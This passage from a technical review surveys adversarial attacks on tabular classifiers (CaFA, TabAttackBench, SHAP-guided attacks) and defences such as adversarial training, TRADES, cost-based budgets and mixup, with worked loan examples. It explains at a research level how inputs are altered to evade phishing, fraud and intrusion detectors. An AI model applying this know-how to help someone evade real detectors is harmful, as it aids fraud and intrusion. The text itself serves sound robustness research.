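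*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and changes highly ranked features more often. Once the predicted label changes, the attack narrows the gap between the last correctly classified row and the first misclassified one. It then moves features back towards their original values while the prediction stays wrong. The attack succeeded on at least 95% of rows for every dataset and model tested, including boosted trees, random forests and a pretrained tabular model, and took no more than ten iterations.

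Those success rates are hard to interpret because the main results omit the size of the changes. With a large enough change, an attacker can reverse the prediction of any model that ever predicts more than one class. Two of the five datasets also have labels that follow exactly from the features. One records which way a balance tips, given the weights and their distances from the centre, and the other records whether a player has won at tic-tac-toe. The attack succeeded on 100% of rows in both, but moving a weight or changing a square can also change the correct label.

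### Comparing models under the same attacks

*TabAttackBench* compares FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It tests them on logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers across eleven datasets, with random noise as a baseline. The L-infinity attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD) were the most consistent, and FGSM often did as well as the other two, which are slower. Logistic regression was the easiest model to fool on the numerical datasets. On the census income data, the transformers withstood larger perturbation budgets than the other models.

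The benchmark's success rate counts every wrong prediction, including those the model would have made without an attack. Logistic regression's clean accuracy on one particle-physics dataset was 63.7%, so an attack that did nothing would score 36%. Random noise scored up to 65.9%. All five attacks come from image research, and none checks relations between features.

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, present an attack designed for tables. CaFA works in three stages:

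1. It mines rules from the training data.
2. It runs a version of PGD that scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole numbers and swaps categories outright.
3. It uses a constraint solver to make the row obey the mined rules while changing as few further features as it can.

An optional addition to the second stage reruns the gradient attack several times and, after each run, freezes the feature that contributed least.

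The mined rules are only approximate. On bank marketing data, 88.3% of real test rows obeyed all of them, and the rules caught 75.1% of the violations that Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately introduced. To test whether the altered rows could exist in practice, Ben-Tov and colleagues used them as guides for editing 11 real phishing pages by hand. At best, about 55% of the pages evaded the detector, and the edited pages looked the same as before. The mined rules didn't improve on this result, and limiting the number of changed features kept the edits just as feasible.

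Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used CaFA to compare a neural network with two kernel machines, which make predictions from a row's similarity to the training rows. Kernel ridge regression uses a fixed measure of similarity, while a recursive feature machine learns which features the measure should emphasise. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy after the full attack, with numerical changes of up to 3% of each feature's range:

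| Dataset | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8% → 38.1% | 92.6% → 36.8% | 95.2% → 56.4% |
| Bank marketing | 87.8% → 80.8% | 89.7% → 85.6% | 89.7% → 66.2% |
| Census income | 84.3% → 61.3% | 72.4% → 45.4% | 80.8% → 33.7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks, but most of their evidence comes from images. In the table, each model ranks first on one dataset. The accuracies after the attack cover only the rows for which CaFA found a valid altered version, so they can exceed clean accuracy. At a budget of 7.5%, for example, kernel ridge regression scored 91.9% on the bank data after the gradient stage, compared with a clean accuracy of 89.7%.

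Class imbalance also complicates the comparison. In the versions of these datasets described by Ben-Tov and colleagues, about 88% of bank customers declined the offer and about 75% of people in the census data had low incomes. If the balance was similar here, the neural network did no better on the clean bank data than a model that always predicted "no", and kernel ridge regression did worse on the clean census data than one that always predicted a low income.

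### How many features an attack has to change

The number of changed features depends heavily on which distance the attack limits or minimises. An L-infinity limit caps only the largest change to any one feature, so an attack can alter more features without exceeding it. In *TabAttackBench*, FGSM, BIM and PGD altered roughly 80–100% of the features on most of the numerical datasets. DeepFool, which minimises the L2 distance, altered 17–24% on one particle-physics dataset, or about five to seven of its 28 features. The Carlini–Wagner attack altered 5–28% of the 50 features in another, but 50–74% in most smaller datasets.

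A low average can mean that the attack failed. Against logistic regression on a speech dataset, for example, Carlini–Wagner changed no features. High averages can also mislead, because they may include changes that don't help the attack. On the census and criminal-justice data, PGD altered about half of the one-hot columns for neural networks, while FGSM and BIM changed almost none. PGD's random start is a likely explanation, since it shifts every column before the attack calculates any gradients.

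The best evidence that changing a few features is enough comes from CaFA, an attack designed to keep that number small. Against two kinds of neural network, its successful and valid attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average, or about two to four of the 10 to 13 in each dataset. Each numerical feature could move by at most a thirtieth of its range, but categorical features could change freely. Freezing the least useful features reduced the number of changes by up to half.

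Tree ensembles show a similar pattern. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on different rows tend to change the same fairly small set of features. They identified this set early and used it to speed up the remaining attacks.

When He and colleagues tried to undo the least useful changes made by their autoencoder attack while keeping the prediction wrong, they reduced the number of changed features in only one case, a neural network trained on phishing data.

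Differences in feature scale can also obscure which features an attack relied on. In an example from *Foe for Fraud* (2025), an attack on a card-fraud detector moved each anonymised feature by 2.2 and the transaction time by the same amount, from 48,884.0 to 48,886.2 seconds. The paper explains the result by saying that the attack targets the anonymised features, but the change in time looks negligible only because time has a much larger scale.

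An attack can succeed without changing the most important features. LowProFool favours the less important ones, yet it reversed most of a neural network's predictions on Ballet and colleagues' credit datasets. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) instead pushes the most important features towards the target class. Its phishing pages, which looked identical to the originals, evaded six models 13.05% of the time on average. The two results are not directly comparable, because a working web page has to satisfy far more constraints than a row of credit data.

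Importance rankings usually describe a feature's average influence across a dataset, but a feature with little influence on most applicants' predictions can still decide the outcome for someone close to the cut-off. An attack needs features that affect the prediction for one particular row and have room to change. CaFA therefore chooses which features to keep by multiplying each feature's change by the slope of the loss at the altered row and dividing by the feature's range.

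### Regression

There is very little comparable evidence for regression. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that researchers could adapt classification attacks by changing the quantity the attack maximises, but that regression lacks the theory and evaluation methods. They suggest this is because regression datasets are scarce, fewer threats are known and classification is simpler.

A regression model has no class to reverse, so the evaluator has to report how much the error grows or choose an error large enough to count as a failure. In linear regression, as with a logistic model's score, the prediction can shift by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction. The largest possible absolute error is therefore |y − ŷ| + ε‖w‖₁, where ŷ is the original prediction. Suppose a model predicts a lender's loss with weights of $1,600, −$900 and $200 on three standardised features. With ε = 0.3, an applicant can lower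 the predicted loss by up to $810. For neural networks and trees, an evaluator would again have to search for the worst case, and a weak search would understate the possible error.

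## Training a neural network on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training uses an attack to find damaging versions of rows and trains the network on them. The attack has to run again after every update because the most damaging change to a row depends on the network's current weights.

### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on unaltered rows. Adversarial training replaces each row's loss with the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

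min over θ of the average over rows (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the rows it produces. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* credits this formulation to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues.

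For logistic regression with an L-infinity budget, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Training is then ordinary logistic regression with every row's score first moved ε‖w‖₁ towards the wrong class, which penalizes large weights. Neural networks have no such exact solution, so developers usually run projected gradient descent (PGD) and train on the worst change it finds. A low training loss may therefore mean that the network withstands every permitted change, or only that PGD missed the damaging ones.

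### One training step by hand

A single training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of rows.
2. Move each row's features in the direction that raises the loss under the current weights.
3. Project the row back into the perturbation set, and repeat the move and the projection as often as the attack requires.
4. Compute the loss on the altered rows with their original labels.
5. Update the weights to reduce that loss.

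In this example, the loan model has weights of 1.6 on the debt ratio, −0.9 on income and 0.2 on card utilisation, and its constant is zero. The batch contains two past borrowers. One defaulted and has standardised values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, which give a score of 0.7 and a default probability of 0.668. The other repaid and has the opposite values, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.4. Opposite values simplify the arithmetic because both rows produce the same change in the weights and their effects on the constant cancel out.

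For the defaulter, the slope of the loss with respect to the features is

(p − 1) × w = −0.332 × (1.6, −0.9, 0.2) = (−0.53, 0.30, −0.07).

The loss rises if the debt ratio falls, income rises or utilisation falls. With a budget of 0.3, the worst row is therefore (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). Its score is −0.11 and its default probability is 0.473, which raises the loss, −ln(p), from 0.403 to 0.750. Four PGD steps of 0.1 would end at the same row, because the projection would cut each change from 0.4 back to 0.3. If the lender had verified the debt ratio, the projection would also reset that feature to 0.5.

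The weights then change by the learning rate times (1 − p) times the altered row. With a learning rate of 0.5, that is

0.5 × 0.527 × (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) = (0.053, 0.132, 0.026).

A standard step would use the unaltered row and its probability instead:

| | Before | After a standard step | After an adversarial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on debt ratio | 1.600 | 1.683 | 1.653 |
| Weight on income | −0.900 | −0.867 | −0.768 |
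| Weight on utilisation | 0.200 | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.700 | 2.816 | 2.647 |
| Default probability, unaltered row | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.682 |
| Default probability, worst case | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.492 |

The two steps improve the ordinary prediction by almost the same amount, but the adversarial step reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far an attacker can shift the score, while the standard step increases it. Most of the reduction comes from income, because the altered defaulter has a high income and training on it makes the model rely on income less. A second adversarial step raises the worst-case probability to 0.511, so the attack no longer overturns the refusal. A second standard step raises it only to 0.492.

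The training objective includes attacks on both borrowers, although a borrower who repays has no reason to look riskier. A developer can restrict the attacks to the critical class, as in the malware experiment described below.

### Attack strength, budget and mixture

Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a k-step attack takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation. *On The Empirical Effectiveness* cites a typical figure of 8–10 times the computation of standard training. The reason to use more steps is that a network trained against a weak attack may learn to withstand only that attack. The number of steps varies widely in practice. Kireev and colleagues used 20 per batch, while the botnet experiment below used 5 in training and 100 in testing.

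Some schedules need less computation. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with standard training and uses altered rows only in the final epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Adversarial retraining generates altered rows once, adds them to the original data and fits the model again. Retraining works with any kind of model, but the altered rows are designed around the old model's weaknesses and may miss the new one's.

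The training budget should match what attackers can afford. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on payments and home loans, attackers with a fixed budget made a profit only if they spent more than the defender had allowed for. A network trained for a $10 budget was still highly vulnerable to attackers with $1,000. Training for too large a budget reduces accuracy. At $30, the payments network lost so much that blanking out the features attackers could change was a better defence against profit-seeking attackers.

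Some developers raise the budget gradually. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) increased it in equal steps from 0.015 to 0.3 over 20 epochs, so the network trained on only small changes at first.

The pure min-max objective uses altered rows alone, as Kireev and colleagues did. A mixture keeps some weight on the original data:

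loss = (1 − α) × loss on the unaltered row + α × loss on the altered row.

Nasir and colleagues set α to 0.5. In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried six values from 0 to 1 on six datasets, three of them image collections. Clean accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points on any dataset, and the best α differed between datasets. They did not measure robust accuracy in these runs, so it is unclear how much protection each mixture would give.

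The modeller must also decide how to treat one-hot columns. Allowing fractional values lets PGD treat every column alike, but it produces impossible rows. Freezing the columns avoids this problem but leaves the network undefended against category swaps. Swapping whole categories keeps the rows valid, but it requires a search alongside the gradient steps. Nasir and colleagues avoided one-hot columns by numbering the categories, but a small change then moves a connection's protocol part of the way towards whichever protocol happens to have the next number.

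### Making the trade-off a setting

Under the min-max objective, a developer who wants more clean accuracy can either reduce ε, which means defending against a weaker attacker, or mix in unaltered rows. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, offer a more direct control. They start by splitting the share of rows that a worst-case attack gets wrong:

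robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Clean error comes from rows that the model misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error comes from rows that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so a permitted change can reverse the prediction. The RLN phishing detector from the previous section had a clean error of 5.6% on phishing links, and the combined attack raised its error to 89.2%, so its boundary error was at least 83.6%.

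Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that reducing clean error can increase robust error. A single feature takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between positive and negative at intervals of ε. A model that follows every switch has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because perturbing the feature can reverse all its predictions. A model that always predicts the positive class has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because perturbations don't change its predictions.

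Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average of

φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ).

The label y is 1 or −1, and the sign of the score f(x) gives the predicted class. The function φ is a loss, such as log(1 + e^(−t)), that shrinks as its input t grows. The first term is small when the score has the correct sign, and the second is small when the original row x and its altered version x′ have scores of the same sign. Lowering λ puts more weight on the second term. In the small example, a very large λ gives the model that follows every switch, and a λ close to zero gives the one that always predicts the positive class.

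*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a form that suits neural networks:

loss on the unaltered row + β × KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities for the altered row differ from those for the original. Training uses a few PGD steps to search for the x′ that makes it largest. For the defaulter in the worked example, before any update, the ordinary loss is 0.403 and the divergence is 0.081, so the ordinary loss is about five times the weighted divergence when β = 1 and about equal to it when β = 5. A developer can train several networks with different values of β and choose the one with the preferred balance of clean and robust accuracy.

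The second term does not use the true label, so it penalises any change in the prediction, even one that corrects a mistake. Only the ordinary loss trains the network to correct mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence for TRADES comes from images. The method won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, and it reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, against at most 47% for the earlier defences in their comparison. These results don't establish how well TRADES would work on a table with a few mutable features.

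### Training against an attacker's costs

PGD needs a set of permitted changes that it can project onto quickly. A dollar budget does not provide one, because some changes, such as buying a new payment card, are all-or-nothing. Kireev and colleagues' attack handles these choices by search, but it needs thousands of model evaluations and can take seconds per row.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness* reports that the evolutionary attack MOEVA takes an average of 36 seconds per malware file, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD. At 36 seconds per row, one pass through 100,000 rows would take almost 42 days, and adversarial training needs a new pass every epoch.

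Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the real set of affordable rows with a larger, simpler one. Because they allow fractional one-hot columns and price them by the cheapest swap, the simplified cost never exceeds the real one, and every row that an attacker can afford remains in the set. They then enlarge the set until it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This makes it easy to find the nearest permitted row. The result is a weighted L1 ball:

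w₁|δ₁| + w₂|δ₂| + … + w_d|δ_d| ≤ ε.

The weights come from the prices in the cost formula. A numerical feature's weight is the price per unit of change in the chosen direction, and a one-hot column's weight is half the price of the cheapest swap.

If a proposed change exceeds the budget, the projection shrinks each feature's change by an amount proportional to that feature's price per unit, and sets to zero any change that would otherwise switch sign. Suppose one feature costs $1 a unit and another $4, and the budget is $6. PGD proposes moving them by 3 and 2 units, which would cost $11. The projection subtracts 0.294 from the first change and four times as much from the second. The new changes are 2.706 and 0.824 units, which together cost $6.

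The method requires the total cost to be the sum of the costs of separate changes, but each cost can be non-linear if transforming the feature makes it linear. In the shared-credit scheme, each payment halves the gap to the maximum score. Kireev and colleagues use the logarithm of that gap, so that every payment moves the transformed feature by the same amount.

Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet networks for 400 epochs on the payments data and 100 on the home loans. They tested the networks with the original search, which makes only real swaps.

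The same projection can give each row its own budget, equal to the attacker's gain minus the desired profit τ, or zero if the gain is smaller than τ. Rows with a budget of zero receive standard training, so the defence concentrates on the rows that are valuable to an attacker. On the payments data, attackers could beat this defence only by accepting a smaller profit than the τ used in training. On the home-loan data, training with a τ of $1 million reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

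Row-specific budgets also helped against attackers who spent the same amount on every row, so Kireev and colleagues recommend these budgets when the attacker's aim is unknown. Both approaches still depend on good estimates of prices and gains.

### Can cheap, unrealistic rows protect against real attacks?

If training on impossible rows gave enough protection, developers could use plain PGD and skip the constraints. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* tests this in three domains by training one model on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, and another on realistic ones, then testing both against realistic attacks.

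In the botnet experiment, the realistic attack was FENCE, which updates related traffic features together. AIMED, the malware attack, edits actual Windows files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. For text, the realistic attack TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one introduces misspellings. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack, in percent:

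| Task | Standard training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |

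PGD training worked perfectly against FENCE even though none of the PGD rows satisfied the traffic constraints. This is probably because both attacks move rows in nearly the same direction and rely most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443. PGD training also reduced clean performance less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the ROC AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE.

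The perfect scores call for some caution because they cover only botnet rows, so a detector that flagged all traffic as malicious would also score 100%. ROC AUC would not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on the cut-off.

In the malware experiment, training on PGD or MOEVA examples, which take little compute to generate, gave almost no protection. The detector was a random forest, which has no useful gradients, so PGD generated examples against a substitute neural network, and the forest was trained on those. MOEVA's examples satisfied all the written constraints but helped no more than PGD's, so meeting the constraints was not enough. AIMED's changes went in a different direction and were roughly 2,000 times as large, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of realism from the benefit of larger changes.

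Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 didn't improve robust accuracy either, and using four times as many misspelled texts brought no further gain. The study concludes that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will. That is a strong claim to base on three domains, but it suggests trying a small set of unrealistic examples first, since PGD can generate 1,500 malware rows in about 3 seconds, whereas AIMED needs about 19 hours.

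Simonetto and colleagues provide further evidence from tables. They trained their five networks with PGD and attacked them with the combined attack CAA, which obeys the feature constraints. The table shows accuracy on the critical class, in percent, before and after adversarial training for two of the networks:

| Data and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 → 95.2 | 10.8 → 56.2 |
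| Phishing, VIME | 92.5 → 93.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8 → 97.3 | 94.0 → 97.1 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 → 95.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 |
| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5 → 78.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| Intensive care, VIME | 72.3 → 72.1 | 50.3 → 52.1 |

The benefit depends heavily on the network as well as the data. On the loan data, adversarial training made RLN highly resistant but barely helped VIME. It failed for TabNet and STG on some datasets, where clean accuracy on the critical class fell as low as zero. The gains on the botnet data may also shrink under a longer search, which reduced both undefended networks in the table to zero accuracy.

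### Regularising each layer

Nasir and colleagues add several terms to the loss of an intrusion detector with two hidden layers. Their method, LARAR, measures how much each layer's output changes when PGD alters a row, relative to the size of the original output. It multiplies this vulnerability score by a weight for the layer and adds the result to the loss. The weights change during training, which is meant to penalize the most vulnerable layer more. Other terms keep the last hidden layer's output and the loss gradients similar for original and altered rows, and small extra classifiers train each layer to predict the label directly.

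The test data contained 16,467 network connections, and the attacks could change each standardised feature by up to 0.3. The "transfer" column shows accuracy on rows that an attack designed against a different model:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% | 1.2 |
| Adversarial, no layer terms | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% | 2.8 |
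| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% | 3.3 |

LARAR is the best of the three, but it still misclassifies about two-thirds of the rows under attack. The PGD results probably overstate robustness. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature only 0.1 from its random starting point, so most features never reach the limit of 0.3. Both adversarially trained networks did better under PGD than under the single-step FGSM, although a well-tuned PGD attack should be at least as strong.

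The layer weights also had the opposite effect to the one Nasir and colleagues intended. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and because the vulnerability scores are always positive, the easiest way to do this is to keep lowering the weights. Both weights started at 1 and ended near −19. A negative weight rewards sensitive layers instead of penalising them, and by the last epoch the layer term was subtracting about 1.4 from the loss. Nasir and colleagues interpret the negative weights as stronger regularisation, but the formula doesn't support that. The improvement over plain adversarial training may come from the other terms, and forcing the weights to stay positive would be a simple way to check.

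### Using worst-case changes to select features

Adversarial LassoNet uses the same kind of training to select features. LassoNet, the method it builds on, gives each feature a direct linear connection to the output as well as a path through the network. A penalty drives many of the linear weights to zero, and a feature whose linear weight is zero can't enter the network either. Huang and colleagues add a one-step attack, which moves each row a fixed L2 distance in the direction that raises the loss most, and train on a mixture of original and altered rows. They hope this discards features that predict well only through accidental patterns in the training data.

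On the six public datasets, with about 50 features selected, Adversarial LassoNet's clean accuracy was 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than LassoNet's. On the mouse-protein data, the average overlap between the features selected in different runs (shared features divided by all features that either run selected) also rose from 0.66 to 0.71. Training time rose from 215 to 472 seconds.

The results on a lung-cancer dataset were less consistent. It has 87 samples and 1,264 measurements per sample:

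| Features selected | LassoNet, test accuracy | Adversarial LassoNet, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| About 250–270 | 62.1% | 76.4% |

Huang and colleagues' main comparison is between LassoNet's best result, which uses 119 features, and the adversarial version's best, which uses 256. The adversarial version is 4.3 points more accurate, but it detects 71.4% of cancers, compared with 85.7% for LassoNet. The test set has only about 17 samples, so a single sample changes accuracy by almost 6 points.

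The experiments measure clean accuracy, agreement between runs and performance on data with different accidental patterns. In the last test, which used coloured images of digits, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. Huang and colleagues did not attack the finished models, so their results support worst-case training as a way to choose more stable features but do not show that the models resist manipulation.

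## Training on rows blended from other rows

In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed training a network on weighted averages of two rows and of their labels. The method adds almost no computation and, unlike adversarial training, needs no attack. It differs from exact fitting, which statisticians also call interpolation, where a model reproduces every training label.

Most developers use mixup to improve clean accuracy. As a defence, it may make predictions change less abruptly and may recover some of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

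### Blending two borrowers

Mixup turns two rows, x₁ and x₂, with labels y₁ and y₂, into a new row and a new label:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Training keeps drawing new pairs of rows and new values of the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Setting α to 1 makes every weight equally likely, while an α close to 0 produces blends that barely differ from one of the two real rows.

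Here is a blend of a borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, with λ = 0.7:

| | Borrower 1 | Borrower 2 | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $50,000 | $90,000 | $62,000 |
| Loan amount | $12,000 | $20,000 | $14,400 |
| Term in months | 36 | 60 | 43.2 |
| Monthly interest rate | 1% | 1.5% | 1.15% |
| Monthly instalment | $398.57 | $507.87 | $431.36 |
| Purpose: debt consolidation | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
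| Purpose: home improvement | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Default label | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The loss on this row is lowest when the network predicts a 70% probability of default.

Nobody could take out this loan, because its term is not a whole number of months and its purpose is 70% debt consolidation and 30% home improvement. Its instalment is also wrong, since the formula gives $424.84 for this amount, rate and term. A blend satisfies any linear rule that both source rows satisfy, but it can break data types and non-linear formulas.

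### Why predictions change more gradually

Standard training checks the network's predictions only at the real rows. Between two rows with different labels, the predicted probability can jump at any point, including right next to one of them. Mixup supplies a target at every point on the line between them.

In the worked example of adversarial training, one borrower defaulted and had standardised values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 for debt ratio, income and card utilisation. The other repaid and had the same values with opposite signs. The two rows are 1.34 apart in L2 distance. If a network fitted their blends perfectly, its predicted probability of default would fall steadily from 1 at the defaulter's row to 0 at the other. Moving the defaulter 0.3 towards the other borrower would lower the probability only to 0.78, and the decision would not reverse until the halfway point.

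Zhang, Cisse and colleagues describe this effect as a penalty on the slope of the loss in the directions of other training rows. An attacker can also move a row in other directions. Going from the defaulter to the other borrower lowers all three features, but the most damaging change in the example lowers the debt ratio and card utilisation and raises income, so blending these two rows gives the model no training targets along that path. A larger dataset adds more lines between rows, but few of them go far in directions that run against the correlations in the data.

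The results on images fit this explanation. On ImageNet, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that mixup raised accuracy under the one-step attack FGSM from 9.3% to 24.8%. Under a ten-step version of the attack, accuracy was 0.1% without mixup and 0.4% with it.

### Blending inside the network

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) blends the network's hidden representations, the numbers that its inner layers compute from a row. For each update, the method picks a layer at random and runs two batches through the network up to that layer. It then blends the two sets of hidden values and their labels with the same weight, and runs the blended values through the remaining layers. The update changes the layers both before and after the blend. If the method picks only hidden layers, the network never receives a fractional category as input, which could be an advantage for tables.

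Manifold Mixup improved accuracy under the one-step attack FGSM, but Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement under the multi-step attack PGD. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under FGSM was 36.3% with standard training, 71.5% with mixup and 77.5% with Manifold Mixup, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network from earlier work. The researchers had expected the method to fall short of full robustness because, like mixup, it covers only some of the directions around each row.

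### Blending attacked rows

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, combine blending with adversarial training. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of rows, blend them with one another, blend their labels with the same weights, and compute the average loss, L_c.
2. Attack each of the original, unblended rows with PGD and keep its original label.
3. Blend the attacked rows and their labels in the same way, and compute the average loss, L_a.
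4. Update the network's weights to reduce (L_c + L_a)/2.

For the two borrowers in the worked example, λ = 0.7 gives a clean blend of (0.20, 0.08, 0.16) and an attacked blend of (0.08, 0.20, 0.04), both with a label of 0.7. With the example's starting weights, the losses are 0.647 and 0.702, and the update would reduce their average, 0.675.

The attack moved each borrower's features by 0.3, but the two blends differ by only 0.12 in each feature. The attack pushed the defaulter and the other borrower in opposite directions, so the changes partly cancelled out. In a two-class problem, a blend of rows from both classes therefore keeps much of the attack's change only if one row has much more weight than the other.

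Lamb and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent for their larger network, before an attack and under 20-step PGD:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 1.4 |
| Mixup | 96.8 | 0.7 | 97.4 | 1.2 |
| Manifold Mixup | 96.9 | 1.7 | 97.5 | 5.2 |
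| Adversarial | 87.7 | 45.1 | 93.9 | 46.5 |
| Interpolated adversarial, mixup | 93.6 | 45.1 | 96.5 | 41.6 |
| Interpolated adversarial, Manifold Mixup | 93.5 | 44.8 | 96.6 | 47.2 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the clean error rate from 4.43% to 12.32%. Interpolated Adversarial Training with mixup lowered it to 6.45%, recovering about three-quarters of the lost accuracy with almost no change in accuracy under PGD. With a smaller network, adversarial training raised clean error from 5.88% to 14.12%, and the interpolated method lowered it to 10.12%, recovering only about half of the loss.

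Lamb and colleagues also checked whether PGD was failing to find damaging changes. Running it for 1,000 steps barely increased the error, attacks designed against other models did less damage, and a large enough budget caused errors every time. These results suggested that the robustness was real.

A later test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, casts serious doubt on it. They trained new networks on CIFAR-10 and added AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent at each network's best point during training, and includes their own method, guided interpolation:

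| Network and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, adversarial | 81.7 | 51.1 | 47.3 |
| Smaller, interpolated adversarial | 90.6 | 41.1 | 36.4 |
| Smaller, guided interpolation | 81.6 | 53.6 | 47.9 |
| Larger, adversarial | 86.7 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Larger, interpolated adversarial | 95.8 | 50.9 | 11.5 |
| Larger, guided interpolation | 86.5 | 55.9 | 51.9 |

Under PGD, the larger network with Interpolated Adversarial Training looked almost as robust as the one with plain adversarial training, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 11.5%, and to 3.9% by the end of training. The smaller network kept more of its robustness, but it still lost 10.8 points under AutoAttack while gaining 8.9 points of clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method and used a shorter training schedule, so an independent repeat would be useful. Even so, their results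 suggest that recovering clean accuracy this way sacrifices much more robustness than the original experiments indicated.

Chen and colleagues blame the straight-line behaviour that mixup encourages. They argue that a robust model should make the same prediction everywhere near a row and then change abruptly between classes. Mixup instead trains the model to lower the probability as soon as the row moves. Once the defaulter's probability has dropped to 0.78, a smaller push in some other direction can reverse the decision.

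Guided interpolation selects rows whose predictions the attack flipped in the previous epoch and blends them in pairs, in equal parts. It then attacks the blends and trains on them alongside ordinary attacked rows. Because every blend is an equal mix, the method doesn't need targets for other mixing ratios. The gain over plain adversarial training was less than one point under AutoAttack for both networks.

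Guided interpolation may also be poorly suited to two-class tables. Chen and colleagues count a blend as useful for training if the attack can move it into a class that neither parent row belongs to. In a two-class table, a blend of one row from each class can't meet this condition because there is no third class.

Both methods' tests used images, and there appears to be no direct test of Interpolated Adversarial Training on tabular data.

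### When blends have the wrong label

Even without an attack, mixup has had mixed results on tabular data. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tried it on six small public datasets. The error rate fell on five, including from 16.3% to 15.2% on phishing data, and stayed the same on the sixth. But the networks trained for only ten epochs, and even with mixup they misclassified 17.3% of the flowers in the Iris dataset, which simple models classify almost perfectly. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from helping undertrained networks.

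In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) list five tabular datasets on which mixup reduced clean accuracy by 7.6 to 12.4 points. One cause is that a blend can land among real rows with a different label. Suppose that borrowers with very low or very high card utilisation tend to default, while those in between repay. A blend of two defaulters from opposite ends then looks like a typical borrower who repays, but mixup labels it a default. Sohn and colleagues removed blends whose nearest real row belonged to neither parent's class. This raised accuracy by over one point on 24 of 38 datasets with more than two classes and made little difference on the other 14.

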